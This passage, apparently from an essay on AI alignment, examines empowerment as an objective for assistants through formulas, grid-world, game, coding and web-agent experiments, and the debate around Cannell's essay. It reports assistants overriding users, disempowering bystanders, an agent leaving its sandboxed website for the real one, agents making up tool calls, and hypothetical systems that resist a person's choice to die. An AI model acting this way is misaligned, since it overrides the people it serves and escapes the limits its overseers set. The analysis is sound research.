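Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ would collect by acting perfectly from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

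Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of $1/2$, the average of one such number. An agent that can go to any of $k$ states and stay there gets the largest of $k$ numbers, which averages $k/(k+1)$. Menu A scores 0.75 and menu B scores 0.83. This is Kreps and Arrow's value-of-flexibility formula with random rewards in place of moods, and it again ranks menus the same way as counting when no state is favoured over another.

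Turner and colleagues point out that their measure is sensitive to the distribution over reward functions. If the only reward function rewards being in an inescapable dead end, that dead end has the greatest possible power. If the three moods used earlier are equally likely, menu A is worth 10 and menu B is worth 6. The distribution replaces the goal family and is more flexible, because it can make a goal unlikely without leaving it out.

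On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave an argument for using random goals anyway. He described a method that penalises a robot for changing its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals, in the hope of also preserving its ability to do what people want. His intuition was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that dies can't do anything, and one that becomes faster can do many things better.

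This seems right for death, serious injury and the loss of general resources such as money. An assistant using a fairly arbitrary family of goals would still have a reason to protect the person from all of these. The argument is less convincing when abilities compete. The open doors and the working switchboard serve different goals, and a random goal is more likely to be about the switches because there are more patterns of switches than rooms.

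### Requiring options to be good enough

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, kept channel capacity but restricted it to behaviour that serves a known goal well enough:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)] \ge \bar{Q}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The agent must choose its actions so that their average $Q$ is at least the threshold $\bar{Q}$. A low threshold leaves ordinary empowerment unchanged, while the highest possible threshold allows only the best actions.

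The two menus show the effect, with the same reading-mood values as in the flexibility example (reading is worth 10 and a switch 0).

| Minimum average value | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 1.58 bits | 1.79 bits |
| 8 | 1.26 bits | 1.04 bits |
| 10 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

At a threshold of 5, the step into traffic has almost no effect on the score, but the person can still press a switch half the time as long as they read the other half. Menu B therefore still scores higher. The restriction applies to the average, so a good option can make up for several useless ones. The solution has the same kind of formula as adding value to entropy, except that one chooses a threshold instead of an exchange rate.

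Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested the measure on small grids in which an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal cell. In one 9-by-9 grid, average empowerment over two steps was 1.93 bits when the goal had no weight and fell towards zero as that weight increased. Empowerment fell less where several routes were about equally good, since the agent could choose among them without giving up much reward.

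In another grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. An agent that gave the goal little weight stopped at the entrance, and one that gave it slightly more weight stopped one cell inside. The agent went through to the goal only when this weight was considerably larger.

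## What experiments with empowering assistants show

Researchers have trained assistants to raise somebody else's empowerment in grid worlds, video games and a code editor, and most of these assistants have been helpful. But the results are weak evidence about whether empowerment gives credit for worthless and harmful states. In some experiments, almost any state the person could reach might have been the one they wanted. In others, the assistant learned from somebody who already avoided useless states. In the two cases where worthless states appeared by accident, they raised the empowerment score.

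### Grids in which any cell could be the goal

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The person heads for a randomly placed goal cell. The assistant can slide the blocks but can't see the goal. To calculate the simple form of empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. A proxy that takes less computation measures how widely the end states are spread (their variance).

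They compared both versions with goal inference in 100 trials per setting. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
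| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |

The empowering assistant was slower than the one that inferred goals, but it never left the person stuck. This is good evidence that an assistant can help without knowing the goal. But the grid had no useless switches or dangerous cells, and any open cell might have been the goal. Counting the cells a person could reach was therefore the same as counting the goals they could attain, so the experiment could not distinguish the two.

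*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks to make the same task harder. Its assistant maximised effective empowerment, the version that depends on how the person actually behaves. With two blocks, it earned about as much reward for the person as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. These grids had no worthless or harmful cells either.

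### A lander that would not land

In Du and colleagues' second experiment, 20 people played a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

The copilot's training reward depended on landing successfully. Du and colleagues added to this reward a bonus of 0.001 times the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random trajectories. Each participant played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus, in an order that varied between participants. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other.

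Participants also said that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the game easier. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some comments suggested that participants had gained stability but lost some control of the side thrusters.

The game had harmful states, since the craft could crash. But crashing lost points under the ordinary game reward, so the copilot didn't depend on the bonus to avoid it. The bonus is also only a proxy for empowerment, based on the variance of final positions. Random gusts of wind would raise that variance without giving the player more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes similar noise in every state.

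The choice of 0.001 as the weight mattered a great deal. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and kept the one that produced the best landings. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft on the ground can't go anywhere and landing therefore earns almost no bonus. Similarly, in the switchboard example, a person who enters the room they wanted scores zero. The experimenters avoided this problem because they knew players wanted to land.

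### A kitchen with many useless arrangements

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score points by preparing dishes. Onions and plates can be in many places, but most of these arrangements bring no dish closer to completion, so the game has many states that are worthless to somebody who wants to cook.

Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a simulated cook, a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows average scores in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is an assistant that estimates the cook's reward, and "proxy" is Du and colleagues' method.

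| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to follow the cook's lead. It waited until the cook put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full.

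The proxy did far worse than random assistance in two of the kitchens. This fits the objection about worthless states, because the proxy gives credit for any spread of outcomes, whether or not it helps with the cooking. Myers and colleagues instead argue that estimates based on random trajectories break down in complicated environments. The same method failed on the grids with many blocks, where useless states were not the problem. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since nobody calculated the exact empowerment in these kitchens.

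The success of effective empowerment is easier to interpret because the simulated cook spends its time cooking. Its actions mostly lead to states that matter for cooking, and those states earn credit. If the cook had spent its time rearranging plates, the assistant would have had a reason to help with that. No real people took part, and Myers and colleagues note that real people may behave differently.

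### Code that somebody meant to write

Ellis and colleagues tested an assistant for programmers that suggests the next piece of code. Their method doesn't count the programs a person could write. It starts with finished programs, picks a random point in each, and asks a language model how predictable the following text is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

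$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and $\hat\pi$ is the probability the language model gives to the next $i$ tokens. The threshold $\eta$ sets how much unpredictability to allow. At $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%, and at $\eta = 4$, at least one in 16. After `for i in range(`, for example, the closing bracket and colon may be easy to predict, but what the loop should do is not, so the assistant learns to write the bracket and colon and then stop.

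Effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about the action, so typing predictable text gives the programmer little of it, and the assistant may as well type that text. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always involve a choice that matters to the programmer. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and changes the program's text, but it doesn't affect how the program runs. The method would still leave that name to the programmer.

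Useless or harmful programs had little chance to earn credit in this experiment. The assistant copies the start of a continuation that somebody wrote, and that writer has already discarded many pointless alternatives. In principle, the writer is the person the assistant will help, but here it was Gemma, a Google language model, which attempted 4,138 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Ellis and colleagues kept Gemma's failed attempts as well as its successful ones, so a program only had to be an attempt at the problem to be included. Under the same rule, the assistant would complete the predictable lines of a computer virus if the training programs included viruses.

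In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems. They had 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the same small language model. One was trained using Ellis and colleagues' method with $\eta = 4$, and the other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

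| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The trained assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. With fewer suggestions to choose from, they accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with about 21. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the trained assistant. Ellis and colleagues report $p = 0.015$ for this preference, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.03.

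These results support the idea that a coding assistant should stop earlier. They don't establish that empowerment is the reason, because any other rule that produced shorter, more cautious suggestions might have pleased people as much. The reported measures also cover only preferences, acceptances and deletions, not whether the finished programs worked.

People's approval can be a poor guide to whether an assistant leaves them more capable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The study was about whether people keep their clarity and act on their own values, not about channel capacity, but it is still a reason not to read too much into the 78%.

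Ellis and colleagues measured whether programs worked in simulations where a large language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems. They tested three assistants with each of two simulated programmers. They report that their training increased the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, an assistant trained on stretches of the same programs without regard to how predictable those stretches were.

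Only one of the six results is close to that figure, with success rising from 9.7% to 28.2%. Across all six, the average gain over the same baseline (trained on the next 20 tokens) is about 107%. The gain over the best alternative in each case ranged from 10% to 151%. The improvement is therefore consistent but usually smaller than the headline figure. The simulated programmer also knew the problem and had instructions to reject any suggestion that would introduce a bug, which filtered out bad code a second time.

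### Useless websites and error messages

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used effective empowerment to measure how capable AI agents are. They did not train the agents to increase the score, and the agents had no person to assist. But the agents navigated realistic websites, where useless states are common, so the results show which states score highly outside a simple grid world.

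The method trains a neural network to estimate how much an agent's action helps predict the text it sees later. The network has no information about goals or rewards. On a small grid and a disc-moving puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the exact values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

The empowerment score also tended to rise and fall with success. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the agent's score on the grid dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and its reward dropped too. Song and colleagues also compared four language models on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. On three of the sites, the correlation between empowerment score and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, they found no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. The correlation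 across all four sites combined was only 0.39.

One of the four models, Qwen, did badly on tasks in the copy of the discussion site Reddit but had an empowerment score close to those of two better models. In 40% of its attempts, it left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. None of those pages could help with its task, but it still received credit for empowerment because it controlled which pages appeared.

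Something similar happened in a customer-service test in which agents had to call software tools. In the airline version, larger models had higher empowerment scores and higher rewards. In the retail version, where the agents completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, smaller models had the higher empowerment scores. They were making up tool calls, and each invalid call produced a different error message. Because the messages depended reliably on what the agent had done, the empowerment measure counted them as influence.

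An error message that varies with the agent's input is much like a dead switch, since the agent controls it and gains nothing. Effective empowerment was supposed to exclude such messages because agents would not bother to produce them, but these agents produced them through incompetence. New users of a piece of software also produce a lot of error messages, so an assistant that maximised this score might have a reason to keep the messages varied instead of preventing the mistakes.

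Song and colleagues acknowledge that having more options is not always better. Their example is a salary negotiation, in which one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Sen made much the same objection to judging a menu by the number of options it contains.

Song and colleagues also created a version of a shop's administration site in which the agent had to find a password on a hidden page. Entering valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts scored −0.094 (the true value can't be negative, but the estimate can). The score therefore rose when the agent gained control of the site, and it would rise equally for an administrator and for an intruder with a stolen password. That makes it useful as an alarm, one of the uses they propose, but an assistant that maximised it would have the same reason to help the intruder log in as to help the administrator.

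### What happens to the person next door

The experiments so far involved only the assistant and the person it was helping. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal on 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant learns to help only the user.

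Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and write the total as $J_B$. They then compare the trained assistant $\pi$ with a reference assistant that acts at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The table gives the share of 100 randomly generated grids in which this happened, for assistants with different powers and two objectives.

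| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some grids, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others, it built a narrow passage and stood in the middle of it. None of this counted against the assistant, because the bystander's losses were not part of the user's score.

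Goal inference harmed bystanders at a higher rate than empowerment in every row, so the harm isn't specific to empowerment. The difference was statistically significant only for the two more powerful assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, and they think this removed the reason to freeze anyone.

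That explanation seems incomplete. The neighbour at the shared panel also acted at random, and the assistant still gained by locking them out, so interference can do harm even when it is expected. The more likely reason is that a bystander on these grids rarely gets in the user's way. The score covers only the user's own position three steps later, so freezing the bystander would usually gain very little, though it might gain much more in a crowded corridor.

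The disempowerment rates also depend on which assistant is used for comparison. In one grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed them. It would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing. The definition also counts any reduction in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so the rates don't show how badly the bystanders fared.

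Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 grids in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 grids and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer.

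The two scores had equal weight in this trial, and Yang and colleagues say there is no obviously correct weighting. Heitzig and Potham similarly criticise earlier work on empowerment for not addressing how to combine several people's interests. A joint score would still miss harms that leave the bystander's control intact, such as loud music all night.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

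No experiment published in 2026 appears to have deliberately given an assisted person useless or dangerous options to test whether an empowering assistant would favour those options. The closest are the switchboard of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a worked example with no trained assistant, and the robot that Ji and colleagues trained to increase its own empowerment. Yang and colleagues did deliberately add a harmful action, but they gave it to the assistant rather than the person.

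Such an experiment would need little compute, since one training run on Yang and colleagues' grids took about three minutes on a single graphics card. Suppose a person is trapped on a 5-by-5 grid, and the assistant can either clear a way out or unlock a panel of five switches that do nothing. Once free, the person can reach at most 25 cells, so their empowerment is at most $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits. With the panel unlocked, they can set the switches to any of $2^5 = 32$ patterns in five steps, which gives 5 bits. An assistant that chooses the option with the higher empowerment should unlock the panel and leave the person trapped.

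Making one of the 25 cells a pit that kills anyone who enters it would test the dangerous case. Covering the pit with a box would leave 24 cells and lower the score by 0.06 bits. An assistant that used only the present score should leave the pit open, while one that added up later scores should cover it if the simulated person stumbled often enough. Varying how often the person stumbled would show whether a trained assistant changes its behaviour near the predicted break-even point.

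## Whether correcting the score gives up goal-agnosticism

A designer could make sure that an assistant on this grid frees the person and covers the pit, but only by giving it some indication that dead switches don't matter and that falling into a pit is bad. Empowerment was attractive because it seemed to need no such information. This suggests a dilemma with four premises:

1. Empowerment gives credit for worthless and harmful states.
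2. Removing that credit requires information about which states are worth having.
3. An objective that uses such information is not goal-agnostic.
4. Empowerment's advantage over goal inference is that it is goal-agnostic.

If all four are true, designers have to choose between a score that rewards the wrong things and one that is no better than inferring goals.

### How well the premises hold up

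The earlier calculations support the first premise. Effective empowerment gives credit for bad options only if the person uses them, as the man who wishes he could stop gambling does.

The claim that a correction needs information about value is almost as secure. A score that depends only on the model's probabilities doesn't change when states are renamed, so it can't rank a medicine above a poison that works equally often.

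In the switchboard example, the model gives even death the same structure as the room a person wanted to enter, because the person has no further choices in either case. A more detailed model would include what the person can do inside the room, which would usually distinguish it from death. It still couldn't distinguish a painful life from a pleasant one that offers the same choices.

Whether a corrected objective still counts as goal-agnostic depends on the definition. The definition used so far rules out any assumption about what the person wants, so a corrected objective doesn't meet it. Heitzig and Potham use the term more loosely, since their robot relies on a list of possible goals and a model of how people would act on each. That model can include habits and social norms, which they describe as "semantically loaded". They also call coverage, the requirement that every state belong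 to some goal, "a very weak form of goal-agnosticism".

The fourth premise matters more than the choice of definition, because few people value ignorance of goals for its own sake. Designers want to avoid particular failures of goal inference: misreading behaviour, missing a change of mind, leaving the true goal off the list of candidates, and manipulating the people whose ratings train the system. Correcting the score gives up empowerment's advantage only to the extent that it brings these failures back.

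### What the reward theorem assumes

Even without a correction, empowerment's supporters have had to make assumptions about what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem that Myers and colleagues believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. The assistant doesn't know the person's reward function, so the theorem treats it as a random draw from a distribution. The distribution can represent one person's possible aims or the different aims of a population.

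The person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and $\beta$ measures how strongly they favour the better ones. For a long enough horizon, the theorem states that:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $e$ is about 2.718, and $J$ is the average reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effective empowerment therefore guarantees a reward of at least $e\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}/\beta$. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.1 in natural units (about 0.14 bits), the guaranteed reward is 0.86 when $\beta = 1$ but only 0.09 when $\beta = 10$. The guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably, although they are usually better at getting what they want. It also sets only a minimum, so a person with low empowerment can still have a high reward, for example after settling in the room they wanted.

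The theorem's main assumption, as Myers and colleagues state it, is that a fixed amount of reward is divided among all the states in the world and every way of dividing it is equally likely. Each state then gets the same share on average, and all states are equally likely to be the person's favourite.

In the small world of seven options used earlier, this gives a 1 in 7 chance that the person wants most of all to step into traffic, and a 3 in 7 chance that their favourite is a dead switch. If the person can choose perfectly among $k$ of $n$ states, the best one has an average share of:

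$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1k\right)$$

That is 26% of the total for menu A (reading, walking and cooking) and 33% for menu B (reading, three dead switches and stepping into traffic). On this assumption, menu B is better for the person.

The assumption has even stranger consequences for the switchboard. Suppose the model has one state for each of the 128 switch patterns and one for each of the four rooms. The person's favourite state then has a 97% chance of being a switch pattern. Over three steps, the working board lets them reach 64 patterns, the best of which has an average share of 3.6%. The open doors let them reach five states, the best of which has an average share of 1.7%. Under the assumption, a robot would therefore be right to block the doors. Adding an eighth switch would raise the 97% chance to 98.5%, even if the person's wishes stayed the same.

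If people are more likely to want some states than others, Myers and colleagues say the argument needs "a correction term" to favour those states. They don't work out the term, but calculating it would require information about what people want. Without either the uniform assumption or the correction, effective empowerment can be high while reward is zero, at least over a short horizon, as when someone who only wants to enter a blocked room flips switches to pass the time.

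The theorem also assumes that the person can reach every state, and its proof requires that the distant future not depend on the person's current state. A game that restarts after each round can meet this condition. But death is permanent in a world that doesn't restart, so the theorem guarantees nothing about fatal options there.

An assistant can calculate empowerment without assuming anything about what people want, but a designer who claims that raising the score will help people does make such an assumption. This makes the dilemma much weaker, because correcting the score replaces an assumption that hardly anyone believes with one that might be roughly right. The new assumption could still be dangerous, since a robot that is confident but mistaken about people's goals could do more damage than one that treats all states alike.

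### How much information each correction needs

Corrections differ greatly in how much they assume. Some need only the judgment that hardly anyone wants to be hit by a car, while others require detailed knowledge of one person. The table shows how the scores of menus A and B change as more information is used.

| What the designer supplies | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about what people want | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
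| A short list of catastrophes to exclude | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits |
| A list of goals that people generally have | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Beliefs about this person's goals | 1.58 bits | 1.26 bits |

In the third row, only reading, walking and cooking count as goals. In the last row, the robot assigns an 80% chance to the person wanting to read and 10% each to walking and cooking. The scores are scaled so that equal chances would give the same scores as the row above.

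Excluding catastrophes brings back very few of the problems of goal inference. The robot doesn't have to interpret anyone's behaviour, and the list of excluded states doesn't go out of date when someone's mood changes. The exclusion is wrong only for the few people who have a good reason to want an excluded state. But it doesn't affect the dead switches, so menu B still ranks higher.

A list of common goals deals with the switches too. Heitzig and Potham think that using no data about the particular person would reduce the risk from mistaken models of people's goals. The robot still can't misread a person's first few steps, because it doesn't use them to guess a goal. But the list can still omit a person's goal, in which case a collector who wants to test old switches would get no help. A long list makes such omissions rarer than a short list of guesses would, but it can't rule them out.

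Beliefs about one person allow the robot to treat the reluctant gambler differently from the neighbour who enjoys an occasional bet. They also bring back every problem with inferring goals, to a degree that depends on how much the robot relies on them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making that degree adjustable. In their measure of individual power, they would replace the plain sum over goals with an average that uses the robot's current beliefs:

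$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g p_t(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $p_t(g)$ is the probability the robot gives to goal $g$ at time $t$, and $C_g(s)$ is the person's capability to attain it. If all the probabilities are equal, this ranks states the same way as the original measure. If one goal has a probability of 1, the robot tries to make that goal as attainable as possible. By setting how quickly the robot learns and unlearns, a designer could choose a point between a purely empowering robot and one that serves an inferred goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as future work and have not tested it.

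In Du and colleagues' corridor, the adjustment could make the robot's choice depend on how likely the person is to want each door. Suppose the robot has time either to open door B for certain or to work on both B and C, which gives each an 80% chance of opening. With an exponent $\zeta$ of 2, the sum inside the logarithm is $p$ for opening only B, where $p$ is the probability that the person wants B, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for working on both doors. The robot therefore opens only B if it is more than 64% sure that the person wants B.

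If the robot is 90% sure the person wants B, but they want C, they can't get through. Suppose the robot's belief moves halfway back towards 50% at each step without new evidence. It drops to 70% and then to 60%, at which point the robot starts working on both doors. This unlearning could help in the simulations where the robot blocked the person's goal and then got no more evidence, provided it could still move the block. But the robot would also gradually forget what it got right, and unlearning can't add the person's goal if it was never on the list.

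Heitzig and Potham also describe a way to keep goal inference and empowerment separate. The robot would infer what its current user wants and help them get it, but it could take only actions it didn't expect to reduce people's long-run power. A mistake about someone's goal would then be less likely to leave them permanently worse off.

This limit still needs a sensible list of goals. If every switch position counts as a goal, the robot could take away someone's option to go for a walk and make up for it by adding a switch. The limit could also prevent the robot from helping people who choose to give up some of their options, such as the couple who want a child.

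The third and fourth premises therefore make the choice look starker than it is. A designer can use some information about value and keep much of the protection that empowerment offered. Avoiding catastrophes takes the least information, ignoring useless options takes more, and respecting differences between people takes the most, so the protection is weakest where people's wishes differ most.

### Whether bad options deserve credit

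Another way out of the dilemma is to deny that the credit is a mistake. Besides separating the amount of freedom from its value, Carter argues that freedom has value whatever the particular options are, which he calls non-specific value. Part of his case is that people can't tell in advance which options will be worth having. Letting them try things that others consider pointless helps them find out, and helps societies make progress.

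A library may have many books that nobody borrows for years, and no librarian can predict which one will change somebody's life. An assistant that removed every book with no borrowers would probably remove some that mattered. For the same reason, any short list of approved goals would probably leave out some that matter.

But the argument supports having a wide range of options more than it supports giving each one equal credit. Money is also valuable whatever its owner ends up buying, but a forged note adds nothing to that value, however uncertain the owner's plans are. If a dead switch has a 1% chance of being as useful as a walk, that is a reason to count it as a hundredth of a walk. Counting it as a whole walk assumes that the designer has no idea which of the two is more likely to be useful.

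Even a little credit causes problems. A designer who takes fallibility seriously shouldn't set a switch's weight to zero, but in the switchboard example any fixed weight above zero eventually favours the board. Limiting the total credit for all the switches would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which options the limit covers.

Fallibility is a weaker reason to give credit for being hit by a car, since that is very unlikely to turn out to be good for someone. Other options that look harmful are more debatable. Most patients would never refuse a blood transfusion that could save their lives, but some would refuse for religious reasons, and many people who disagree with them think they should be able to. A list based on what most people want could leave out the option to refuse.

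This example also raises the charge of paternalism. If an assistant gives an option no credit, it has no reason to provide that option, but removing it doesn't in itself raise the score. Paternalism is a greater danger when an option counts against the score, because the assistant then gains by removing it. It might, for example, make it impossible for a patient who wants to refuse treatment to do so. Even an option that merely gets no credit can be lost if the assistant needs the same time or money for something else.

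Plain empowerment doesn't protect people from paternalism either, as the break-even probabilities for the fatal action showed. An assistant that added up future scores could also discourage people from making even carefully considered commitments that reduce their choices. Carter's argument gives a designer good reason to leave room for unusual wishes, but it doesn't justify a score that can rank a board of dead switches above four open doors.

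### Whether the error shrinks over time

Jacob Cannell defends empowerment on different grounds in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. People with very different long-term goals need many of the same things to achieve them, such as health, money, knowledge and influence. Cannell argues that the further ahead people plan, the more the best plans for almost any reasonable goal converge on acquiring these things. He concludes that a safe AI system wouldn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

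Cannell cites a grid-world experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tries to increase another agent's choices. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it moved aside and let the other agent go down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside would have fewer places to go. The longer horizon probably helped because the tunnel restricts the agent only for a while. This result supports Cannell's view that looking further ahead can correct some errors.

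Cannell gave a similar answer when a commenter raised the problem of the computer copilot that hovered instead of landing. He replied that the game was too short, and that an assistant with a long enough horizon would land if the craft could run out of fuel and kill its pilot, and a safe landing led to years of further activity. That seems right, and it covers many cases in which a person briefly gives up some options to gain more later.

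The argument is less convincing as a defence of channel capacity. Health and money are useful for most goals, but that doesn't show that a count of distinguishable futures measures them. The switchboard is useful for almost no goal, yet it scores higher than the doors, and the gap can grow as the horizon lengthens.

One commenter described a more extreme case, in which an AI system makes a person press keys on a machine that encrypts their input and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no idea how to bring about anything they wanted. Cannell acknowledges a related problem in his essay. Some fairly short sequences of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody could feasibly work them out. He suggests counting only the states that a person could realistically reach. This would reduce the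 credit for the encrypted machine, but not for a row of ordinary switches that anyone can flip.

Even a perfect measure of useful means would not settle when to use them. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI system with the goal of making him powerful would give no weight to what he might do with the power, and would prefer that he not use it, because he might use it up. He worried that such a system would persuade or alter people until they all wanted only power, however different their values had been at first.

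Cannell replied that empowering someone over the long term is nearly the same as helping them achieve their own long-term goals, whatever those are. He saw no reason for the system to change those goals, and said it would also give people power over itself. But he accepted that a system with a very long horizon would favour saving over spending.

To see why this concession matters, suppose a woman's savings double every year and she cares only about how much she spends over ten years. Her best plan is to save for nine years and spend everything in the tenth. An assistant that maximizes her wealth would also have her save for the first nine years, but it would have her keep saving in the tenth. If the period is extended to 100 years, the two plans match for 99 of them, but she still gets all her enjoyment in the one year when they differ. This difference does no harm if the assistant merely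 hands over the money, but it matters if the assistant can talk her out of spending it or make it harder to spend.

Another commenter objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Cannell had written that curiosity, social status and even fun derive from empowerment. The commenter pointed out that this could be a claim about why fun evolved or about what people want when they have fun. Evolution may have given people a taste for fun because playful animals gained more control over their surroundings, but that would not mean people have fun in order to gain control.

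Cannell mostly accepted the evolutionary reading, in which the desire for fun is built in. If that reading is right, the convergence of long-term plans can't show that empowerment covers everything people want. The painful chair, for example, leaves empowerment unchanged whether the horizon is an hour or fifty years.

The sharpest disagreement was about suicide. The commenter JenniferRM imagined someone who has lived a full life for 500 years and then decides to die. She predicted that an AI system maximising this person's empowerment would resist. Cannell agreed, but counted that resistance in empowerment's favour. He argued that suffering or illness usually causes the wish to die, and that most people would rather have the suffering removed. Another commenter answered that several countries permit euthanasia and that it can be the right choice.

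Cannell's argument is strong when treatment could relieve a patient's suffering, but much weaker when nobody can relieve it. The two kinds of patient get the same empowerment score if they have the same amount of control.

The "almost" in the essay's title leaves room for these objections. Cannell proposed using empowerment for the long term and learned human values for the short term, which he expected to be much easier to learn. A designer would then have to decide where the short term ends. One of his critics pointed out that if the long term starts too soon, the system is short-sighted about power, and if it starts too late, the system never lets people spend their money. Cannell suggested matching the system's discount rate to the human one, but to do that the designer would have to find out how people weigh the present against the future.
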